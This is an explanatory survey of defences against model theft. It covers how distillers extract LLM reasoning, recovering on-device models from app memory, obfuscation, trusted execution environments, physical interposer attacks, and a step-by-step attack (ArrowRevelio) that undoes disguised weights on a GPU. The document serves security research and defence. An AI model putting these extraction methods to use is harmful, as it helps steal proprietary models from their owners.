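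China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique. Anthropic and the American agencies also accept that distillation itself is legitimate, but they object to copying without permission, through false accounts and in breach of the services' terms.

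*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the original accusation about R1 in a 2025 *Nature* article. The *Nature* article came out before the 2026 disclosures, so it doesn't address the newer charges about Claude.

### Protecting the reasoning

Most of the new defences protect the model's reasoning, because companies have to give answers to the customers who pay for them, who can usually manage without the full reasoning.

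Summaries are the oldest of these defences. A newer one ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic returns the reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted blocks, which the program sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from them. Distillers had learned to expose the contents of a block by changing the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages. If any of these differ, the service returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning.

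This check applies to every API account (one that lets programs query the model) on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller whose account has been closed can't easily continue the same conversations from another.

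*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar defence at OpenAI. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check for hidden reasoning in what its models send to outside software tools. 许 describes a two-stage classifier at Anthropic that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, including by having it translated into another language.

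Both companies also act against accounts used for distillation. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands, some within two hours of starting an attack, and sets stricter usage limits for customers who keep trying to distil its models. It has tightened identity checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often opened accounts through them.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The figure describes real distillers on a live service, so it is more informative than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and the count leaves out what distillers learn from answers and summaries.

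OpenAI's figure comes from its own test, whose results it announced on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei reports that attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. An automatically generated bulletin, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that the test used six attacking models.

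At a rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces if nobody closed the accounts. The rate applies only to the attacks OpenAI tried, and ModelGuard-W did well against a simple attack but not against a better one. Nobody has proved a limit on what a new attack could extract from GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When the copier keeps training

The amount of text stolen doesn't show how good the copier's surrogate will be, so researchers usually train a surrogate on the victim's output and test it straight away. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would continue training the surrogate with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and its weights shift towards whatever produced correct ones. Many developers already distil and then use reinforcement learning when they build their own models.

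Javaheri and colleagues first compared distillation and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. They explain this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If a surrogate solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Distillation raised pass@*k* for large *k*, so the surrogate could occasionally solve problems that had been beyond it. Reinforcement learning could then reward those rare successes and make them more frequent.

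Javaheri and colleagues next tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the victim's choice of tokens so that the text harms any surrogate trained on it. MAD does something similar with a classifier's scores. The victim had 1.5 billion parameters and the surrogate had 0.5 billion. They tested the defence at three strengths, which reduced the victim's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

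Right after distillation, the defence appeared to work, because surrogates trained on the altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths, and those surrogates outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the victim's text was so bad that surrogates could learn little from it. A company would be unlikely to accept even the 10% loss.

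Their last experiments tested whether summaries protect the reasoning. They gave a weak model the victim's answer and summary and had it reconstruct the full reasoning. The reconstruction didn't have to match what the victim had written, as long as it worked equally well for training the surrogate. The victim was an open model with 14 billion parameters, so they could also train a surrogate on its real traces for comparison. Each surrogate had 3 billion parameters.

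The surrogate trained on reconstructed reasoning started out worse than the other surrogate, but after reinforcement learning it did about as well on the two harder problem sets. The main comparison leaves out an easier set, on which training on reconstructions sometimes made the surrogate lose more of its existing ability.

Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and again found similar results for both kinds of surrogate. They used a version of the August method to obtain the real traces. They couldn't make the comparison for a Gemini model because Google had already closed the leak. They told all three companies about their findings before publishing.

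The antidistillation sampling experiment shows that testing a surrogate straight after distillation can make a defence look better than it is. The evidence against summaries is less general because the surrogates were far smaller than commercial models and the tests covered only mathematics.

OpenAI got a different result on coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei reports that surrogates trained on exact traces still did better than those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both findings could be right, since the subject matter differed, OpenAI's surrogates had only light further training, and Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries before using them. If their result holds for large models, a copier could lose 99% of the stolen reasoning tokens and still do nearly as well with summaries.

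They doubt that any defence applied to single answers can solve the problem, because a mathematician and a copier may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would harm both. Refusing all questions on a subject can work if the company is willing to lose honest customers. For example, Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped one attempt to distil the model's cybersecurity skills.

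For other subjects, Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many queries. They believe companies mostly find such patterns only after the data has been taken, although Anthropic's fastest account closures suggest this may be changing. Covert learning shows that some learners can hide their purpose from any efficient observer, but no one has shown that this works for distilling a language model.

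### How much distillation explains

The American agencies claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that distillation took place. Proving the stronger claim would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone usually improved a model more than distillation alone, and a company has to supply its own computing power for reinforcement learning. The amount of distilled data can also look small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1% of Anthropic's February total, and even the billions of tokens in the advisory are few compared with the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training a large model.

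The accusers also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It said that people who didn't know about the campaigns would mistake the Chinese laboratories' fast progress for proof that the restrictions don't work.

But a small amount of data can matter a lot late in training, when a model already has the general ability and needs examples of a particular skill. In the mathematics experiments, distillation also gave the best results when reinforcement learning followed it. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which suggests that they found the data useful.

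The evidence suggests that distillation helps a competent laboratory catch up in particular skills, but it doesn't establish that these companies would have made little progress without it. If distillation is the core of their strategy, a lasting 90 to 99% fall in the data they can collect should noticeably slow improvement in their next models, unless they can get similar data from less protected services.

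### What the defences cost customers

Some honest developers edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example to save money by shortening it or to change the tools available to the model. Anthropic's new check can make their programs fail until the developers rewrite them. Developers can instead have the affected reasoning removed, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic recommends removing the reasoning only as a temporary measure and offers replacements for the most common kinds of editing.

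许 puts the error rate of Anthropic's classifier below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests for every million legitimate ones. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, to make repeated attacks more expensive. Honest customers therefore also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model carries out long tasks on its own. The reasoning isn't always a reliable account of the model's actions, but it often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong. A customer who can't read it may not notice a problem until the model has deleted something important.

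The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend that companies that suspect distillation subtly alter their models' answers. They warn that distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would probably not run those checks, and could keep using the worse answers without knowing it.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises the same concern about a restriction on using Claude Fable to develop advanced language models. The restriction makes the model less helpful without telling the user, and the essay argues that it will probably also affect ordinary AI research and safety work because the boundary between these fields is so blurred. When Fable's safeguards detect distillation, however, they pass the request to a less capable Claude model and tell the user, so a customer flagged by mistake at least knows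 about it and can complain.

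## Models shipped on phones and other devices

Most of the attacks described so far rely on a model's answers. When the model is stored on a user's phone, the user can often unpack the app and copy the model file instead.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how often Android apps leave their models unprotected. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Since encrypted data looks random, they counted a model file as protected only if its bytes were almost perfectly random and it wasn't merely compressed. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) didn't protect their models at all. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of apps with on-device models used it. Of the 6,522 models found across all three stores, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected.

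Some of these models are valuable. One supplier of face recognition charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. More than 100 of the apps offered banking or loans and used models to check customers' identities. A stolen copy of such a model would make those checks easier to fool.

Newer surveys still find many unprotected models. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were readable. Many were copies of each other, and 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were readable. The earlier survey drew on a different collection of apps, so the lower figures here don't show that protection has improved. Nayan and colleagues report that the readable share rose during the years they covered.

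In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined the models that Apple builds into its own systems for jobs such as filtering spam and ranking search results. They took most of the models from firmware that anyone can download. Of 1,137 model files and bundles, 368 (32%) exposed unencrypted weights. The total counts a model again when it appears on another Apple system, and it depends on a loose test for recognising weights, which accepts a file even if every number sampled from it is the same. A stricter test cuts the number of exposed weight files from 281 to 238.

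### Why encrypting the file isn't enough

Encrypting a model file slows an app very little. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds. Encryption stops a thief from collecting models in bulk by unpacking thousands of apps. But the processor can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into memory before it can use the model, and the phone's owner can copy them from there.

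Sun and colleagues built a tool that extracts decrypted models from a running app's memory. It uses Frida, a widely used program for adding code to running apps. The tool detects when the app releases a large block of memory, since by then the app has finished decrypting the model. It copies the block and searches it for signs of a model, such as the names of common layer types. If the format is unfamiliar, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

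Researchers tested a tool that extracts decrypted models from memory on 82 apps, and got the model to run in 29 of them. The tool recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 29, or 62%. Extra layers of encryption didn't prevent this. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. App developers often buy models from the same few suppliers, so the models recovered from those 18 apps were used in 347 apps.

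Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect them.

Other researchers have had less success with the same approach. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that the approach missed nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered none in usable form. Some apps resisted the added code, while others required a local phone number or bank account to run the model. Such obstacles matter more to a researcher testing many apps than to a thief who wants one particular model and can open a bank account to get it.

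A thief may not need to locate a model's weights to use it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app that run its model and writes a script to call them directly, bypassing checks such as licence verification. It made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%) reusable. However, unauthorised use of a model through the original app doesn't necessarily give a thief its weights.

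### Hiding the model in the app's code

Obfuscation leaves the model runnable but makes it hard to read. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, combined five methods for models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format on phones:

1. *Renaming.* A label such as "Conv2D", which identifies a convolutional layer, becomes a random string. Each layer gets a different name, even if two layers do the same job.

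2. *Moving the weights.* The tool takes the weights out of the model file and puts them into the compiled software library that runs the model.

3. *False sizes.* The file gives misleading information about how many numbers each layer produces. The modified library ignores it.

4. *False connections.* The file shows links between layers that the library doesn't use.

5. *False layers.* The file includes extra layers that have no effect on the answer.

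The obfuscated versions of ten models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The larger library also added between 3 and 60 megabytes to the app, which is a lot when the model may take up only 5 megabytes.

Zhou and colleagues designed the tool to defeat people who inspect the app's files. It gives much less protection against someone who watches the app run, because the modified library has to use the real weights and ignore the false layers. An observer can record the calculations the library performs and the numbers it uses in them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of attack extracted 98.76% of the weights.

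*DynaMO* (2024) keeps some of the real weights out of memory. If two weights in a layer are 2 and −4, the app could store 6 and −12 instead, which makes the layer's output three times too large, and have a later step divide by three. An observer sees the wrong weights and can't easily distinguish the correcting step from the rest of the model's arithmetic. Huang and colleagues report that this lowered the share of weights extracted to 52.52% and increased memory use by 28.1%.

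But that percentage understates the risk of theft. Someone who copies the altered layer together with the correcting step gets a model that gives the right answers, without knowing that the original weights were 2 and −4. Huang and colleagues identify this as a general limit on obfuscation, because the hidden pieces must still combine into the original model whenever the app uses it. Compiling the model into machine code doesn't remove the problem. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REDLC that reconstructed 18 common models from their compiled versions with 99% accuracy.

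None of these tools has a cryptographic proof of security, unlike the program obfuscation that theorists study. They make stealing a model take more skill and time, and how much more depends on which attack tools the thief can get.

### Running the whole model inside a TEE

A TEE addresses the weakness that encryption and obfuscation share, because the app decrypts the weights where the device's owner can't read them. The company also needs a way to deliver the weights without the owner intercepting them. A typical system works as follows:

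1. *Isolation.* The processor reserves an area of memory and blocks all outside software from reading it, including the operating system.

2. *Measurement.* The device loads a program for running the model into this area. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may read it. The hardware computes a hash of the program, which changes if anybody alters it.

3. *Attestation.* The hardware signs a statement containing the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer has vouched for. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

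4. *Release of the key.* If both are correct, the model's owner sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The program decrypts the weights there and runs the model, and only the answers leave.

Attestation stops a user from extracting the weights by replacing the program with one that saves them to a file. The replacement would have a different hash, so the model's owner would refuse to send the key. In *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which runs language models on a user's device, the owner sends the weights themselves at this stage, so they aren't on the device until the check has succeeded.

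### Speed and memory

Most recent phones use Arm processors with a TEE called TrustZone. Manufacturers use it mainly for small services such as face unlock and copy protection for films, and other developers have only limited access. TrustZone also traditionally sets aside a fixed amount of memory, too little for a large model. Researchers have found ways around this, such as TZ-LLM, a system that expands and shrinks the secure memory as needed and lets the TEE use the phone's AI chip.

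Arm has designed a more flexible successor, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). It can protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and has no fixed memory limit. When Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE in 2026, nobody sold hardware with CCA, so they used a prototype on a small circuit board. With a language model of one billion parameters, a typical chatbot answer took 290 seconds instead of 278. A modern phone would be much faster, but this test doesn't establish exactly how much CCA will slow it down.

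A microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors and appliances, may have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the model in ordinary memory and uses the TEE to block other software from reading it.

Servers have far more memory. Intel offers two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. TDX is easier to use, but it requires the model's owner to trust a complete operating system. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor for data centres, has its own protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured all three with Meta's Llama 2 language models.

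| Hardware | Slowdown from protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, TrustZone (TZ-LLM) | 5.2–28.3% before the first token, then 1.3–4.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| Prototype board, Arm CCA | 4.1–5.1% per answer | Abdollahi and colleagues |
| Microcontroller, TrustZone | 0.07% | Kiri and colleagues |
| Server processor, Intel SGX | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Server processor, Intel TDX | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
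| Two server processors, Intel TDX | 12.1–23.8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Graphics processor, Nvidia H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |

Two processors lose more speed than one partly because they have to encrypt everything they send each other. This affects large models most. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two it generated text more slowly than people read.

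Each figure in the table compares the same hardware with and without protection. A company that moves its model from an ordinary graphics processor to a protected central processor also loses the graphics processor's speed, which can matter far more than the overhead shown. Many designs therefore protect only part of the work and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor.

### What the guarantee rests on

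The security of a trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on the particular hardware and on several assumptions. One is that the manufacturer is honest and keeps its keys safe, because anyone who can create a valid signing key can make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE.

The firmware that enforces the isolation must also be free of serious errors. Designers try to keep it small so that people can check it thoroughly. In Arm's CCA, the component that manages protected memory has about 27,000 lines of code. CCA doesn't need to trust the hypervisor, which manages ordinary virtual machines and has about 300,000 lines. Kiri and colleagues keep the code for running the model out of the most trusted part of the chip for the same reason. An error in that code could expose the model, but not the device's other secrets.

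The program inside the TEE must also be free of bugs that leak the model's weights. Attestation only shows which program is running, so a genuine program with such a bug will still pass the check.

Finally, the hardware must not leak information through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power use. Liu and Wang worked out the architecture of models on a device from its power consumption, according to Huang and colleagues. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe another experiment that timed a cache, a small fast memory that programs share. The information gained made copying a model up to 5.8 times as effective. Blocking access to memory doesn't by itself hide timing or power use.

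Published designs often leave side channels and some physical attacks out of their threat models. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels in the processor. Kiri and colleagues assume that the attacker has the device and can read its storage chip, but they exclude side channels, deliberately induced hardware faults and invasive changes to the chip. These exclusions are usual for TrustZone, but an attacker who has the device can attempt all three.

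Even a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE) would leave the model open to attacks that need only its answers to queries. A phone's owner can query the model as often as the phone allows, without paying for each answer, and the company may never see the queries. Kiri and colleagues address this by having the device enforce a limit, set by the company, on how often the model runs.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

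In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or interfere with the signals. The attackers also need full control of the server's ordinary software.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

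| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed protected data in Intel SGX, and defeated attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the secret key that SGX uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |

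The attacks exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. Intel's earlier SGX for desktop computers avoided this by changing the encryption with every write and checking that nobody had put back old data. These measures limited the protected memory to a few hundred megabytes at most, and Intel dropped both to support the much larger memories that servers need. That change exposed server TEEs to these attacks, but it is also part of the reason they can run large language models.

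Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading the memory of one program. The thief can run an ordinary program on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that the program is running inside a genuine TEE. A company that trusts the statement will send the thief the decryption key for its model. TEE.fail also shows that the attack can undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which relies on the server's TEE as well as the graphics chip.

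The attacks cost less than a phone to carry out, but Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to prevent attacks that require physical access to the memory connections. AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix.

Excluding physical attacks is easier to justify for a cloud data centre than for a phone. The person who wants the model's weights is usually a remote customer, and an attacker would have to get past guards and locked doors or bribe staff to reach the server. The cloud company would also lose business if its customers found an interposer in one of its servers.

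When a company ships its model to users, the person most likely to steal it owns the device it runs on. The owner can open the case, control all the ordinary software, work unnoticed for months, and buy another device after ruining the first. If every customer receives the same weights, an attacker who extracts them from one device has the model that all the customers use.

The 2025 attacks are easier to repeat on servers that a company installs on a customer's premises than on phones, because the servers' memory modules plug into sockets. Phones usually have their memory soldered in place, often directly on top of the processor. An owner would need different equipment and more skill to attack a phone, but nobody has proved a minimum cost for doing so.

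A manufacturer that learns of a stolen attestation key can revoke it, so model owners stop trusting statements signed with it. Revocation prevents the thief from using that key to obtain more models, but it can't recover weights the thief has already copied.

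## ArrowCloak: disguised weights on an untrusted GPU

Running a model in a TEE usually means giving up the speed of a graphics processor (GPU), which Zhang and colleagues say is about 30 times as fast as a TEE. GPUs with a protected mode are mainly server chips, so the owner of a laptop or phone can read everything its GPU handles.

Nearly all of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Passing *m* tokens through a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs takes *m* × *n*² multiplications, while a step such as ReLU takes about *m* × *n* operations. In BERT, a small language model whose layers are 768 numbers wide, the multiplication therefore takes hundreds of times more operations. Designers want to keep the less demanding steps in the TEE and send the multiplications to the GPU. But the GPU needs the weights, so the user can copy them unless the TEE disguises them first.

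Most of these designs assume that the user runs the software as intended but records whatever reaches the GPU, and that nobody can break into the TEE. They usually protect a fine-tuned model, meaning a public model that a company has trained further on its own data. The user can download the same public model, and every attack in this section uses it.

### Hiding only some of the layers

The simplest schemes keep some weights in the TEE and leave the rest exposed. Zhang and colleagues tested schemes that hid the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of weights, or a random fifth of the layers. They also tested ShadowNet, which keeps steps such as ReLU in the TEE and lightly disguises the other layers. Their attacker took the public model, swapped in the exposed private layers, and trained the result on a few of the victim model's outputs.

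For one CIFAR-100 classifier, this gave a surrogate with 70.11% accuracy when the TEE hid only the last layer. An attacker with no exposed weights reached 15.41%, and one with all of them reached 81.63%. ShadowNet did worst. On average, surrogates made against it were 4.28 times as accurate as those made from answers alone, the same as with no protection. (The range of 3.76 to 3.92 in the paper's summary covers only three of the five schemes.)

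Hiding more layers helps, but the owner can't tell in advance how many to hide. For one network, reducing the attack to the black-box level required the TEE to do all of the arithmetic on CIFAR-10, but only 39.44% on another image dataset.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting the model after training. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the exposed layers contain what it learned from private data. Their design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The company trains only small added pieces, called slices, which stay in the TEE. The GPU holds only the unchanged public model, so a user who copies everything on it gets no private weights.

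TEESlice had less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier schemes. Surrogates made against it were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those made from answers alone, which Zhang and colleagues treat as equivalent to hiding the whole model. Some gaps were larger. For one classifier, the surrogate's accuracy was 30.87% against TEESlice and 14.62% from answers alone. The company also has to build its model this way from the start, so TEESlice can't protect an existing model.

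### Scaling, reordering and ArrowMatch

Other designers disguise the private weights before putting them on the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes the common pattern as mask, offload and restore. The TEE alters the weights, the GPU multiplies by the altered weights, and the TEE corrects the result. Offloading is only worthwhile if the correction takes much less computation than the multiplication.

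Scaling the weights disguises them and takes little computation. Suppose a neuron's weight vector is (3, 4). The TEE doubles it and gives the GPU (6, 8). For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns 6 + 16 = 22, and the TEE halves this to get the correct answer, 11. Shuffling a layer's weight vectors also takes little computation, and it keeps the user from knowing which neuron each vector belongs to.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, defeated both disguises with an attack called ArrowMatch. Drawn as arrows, (3, 4) has length 5 and (6, 8) has length 10, but they point in the same direction. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by both lengths:

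(3 × 6 + 4 × 8) / (5 × 10) = 1

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Fine-tuning usually turns a vector only slightly, so the public model might have (3.1, 3.9) where the private one has (3, 4). The public vector's similarity to the exposed vector (6, 8) is 0.9996, while an unrelated public vector such as (4, −3) scores 0. The attacker can undo the shuffling by comparing every exposed vector with every public one, then use some of the victim model's answers to adjust the lengths and finish the surrogate. Five widely used schemes had this weakness.

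### How ArrowCloak changes the directions

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as the remedy. Before shuffling a layer's vectors, it replaces each vector *w*ᵢ with

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret random numbers, different for each vector. The mask *v* is the same for the whole layer, and is itself a random weighted sum of the layer's vectors.

Suppose a layer has the three vectors below, and the mask is simply their sum, (0, 0, 6).

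| Private vector | Scale *p* | Multiple of the mask *q* | Vector on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | 2 | 20 | (6, 8, 122) |
| (4, −3, 2) | 3 | 5 | (12, −9, 36) |
| (−7, −1, 3) | 1 | 12 | (−7, −1, 75) |

The first disguised vector now has a similarity of 0.28 to its original and 0.37 to the second private vector, so ArrowMatch would wrongly pair it with the second.

The correction still takes little computation. For the input (1, 2, 1), the GPU returns 144 for the first vector. The TEE multiplies the input by the mask to get 6, subtracts 20 × 6 from 144 to get 24, and halves that to get the correct answer, 12. It can use the same 6 to correct the results for the other two vectors. A real layer may have thousands of vectors, but the TEE multiplies the input by only one vector, the mask.

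### The mistaken hardness argument

ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box level. Wang and colleagues also argued that no other efficient attack was likely to succeed, because recovering the weights was an instance of Learning with Errors (LWE). Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem, which generalises the learning parity with noise problem used in covert learning. The attacker receives a table of random numbers *A* and a list

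*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*)

and has to find the secret numbers *s*. The errors *e* are small and unknown, and "mod *q*" means that the arithmetic wraps around at *q*, like hours on a clock. As in covert learning, the errors are what make the equations hard to solve.

For ArrowCloak, it is true that

public weights = exposed weights × reversal of the disguise + change made by fine-tuning

This has the same form as LWE. The public weights are *b*, the exposed weights are *A*, the reversal is the secret, and the change made by fine-tuning is the error.

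In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found three faults in this argument. The most serious is that the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE, Wang and colleagues would have had to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem. A method for breaking ArrowCloak would then also solve LWE, which experts believe is infeasible. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE. At best, this shows that solving LWE would be one way to break ArrowCloak, and it leaves open whether there is an easier one.

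For example, finding the shortest route through a set of towns is hard in general, but an instance where all the towns lie along one straight road can be solved by driving from one end to the other.

The arithmetic is also wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so the argument multiplies every quantity by a large constant and rounds it. But the product of two scaled numbers contains the constant twice, while the other terms contain it once. With a constant of 100, the true equation 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 becomes 50 × 50 = 25, which is false. The argument does not correct for this.

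Finally, LWE is hard when *A* is random and the errors are independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve with enough spread. Liu and colleagues found that the changes passed the bell-curve test in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model, but in only one of 48 layers of an image classifier. Their attack still matched the BERT model's vectors perfectly.

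Chiang and colleagues had independently published a criticism of the LWE argument on 31 July. A scheme with a faulty proof could still be secure for some other reason, so Liu and colleagues also looked for an attack.

### Finding and removing the shared mask

Their attack, ArrowRevelio, uses only the public model and the exposed weights, without querying the victim. It exploits the fact that every vector in a layer contains some multiple of the same mask. These multiples form the columns of a rank-one matrix, and shuffling the columns doesn't change its rank.

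1. *Estimate the mask's direction.* A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the exposed vectors differ most. In the example, they differ mostly in the third number (122, 36 and 75), which roughly gives away the mask. Real layers give a much better estimate because they have hundreds of vectors or more, and the mask, being a sum of many of them, is very long.

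2. *Remove that direction.* The attacker discards the part of every vector that lies along the mask. The exposed vectors in the example become (6, 8), (12, −9) and (−7, −1). If fine-tuning hardly changed the model, the public vectors become (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−7, −1).

3. *Match the vectors.* The remaining directions agree again, as they did for ArrowMatch. The attacker finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which undoes the shuffling.

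4. *Rebuild the weights.* For each pair, the attacker calculates which scale and multiple of the mask would best turn the public vector into the exposed one. Subtracting the mask from the exposed vector and dividing by the scale gives the private weights.

The rebuilt vectors keep the changes from fine-tuning, except along the mask's direction. There, the attacker can't separate the private weights from the mask and in effect uses the public model's values. The attacker loses very little, since this affects only one of BERT's 768 dimensions.

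Liu and colleagues also prove how accurate the first step must be. If θ is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, then

sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ

where λ measures the strength of the mask and δ the strength of everything else in the exposed weights. Under fairly mild conditions, δ/λ shrinks as layers get wider, so the attack should work better on larger models. In the three classifiers they measured, δ/λ was always below 0.0006, and the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees off.

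They then ran the full attack on those classifiers. The last column gives the surrogate's fidelity.

| Victim | Vectors matched correctly | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| Film review classifier (BERT) | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| Film review classifier (GPT-2) | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

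The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT. It also matched 99.92% of vectors in a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and 100% in two image generators. The copied generators are weaker evidence of theft because their pictures kept the main subject but differed from the originals in the details.

The attack fails without the right public model. When the researchers used a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained from scratch, they matched only 0.09% of the vectors, and the surrogate was little better than guessing. But an attacker can test each candidate by checking how clearly its vectors pair up with the exposed ones. The right model scored 0.805 on this measure and the wrong one 0.009. A company that trained its own base model and kept it secret would avoid this attack.

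### The cost of a stronger mask

An obvious fix is to use several masks and add a different mixture of them to each vector. Liu and colleagues tried this on the BERT classifier. The last column compares the TEE's correction work with the work it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Number of masks | Vectors matched correctly | Agreement with victim | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|---|
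| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

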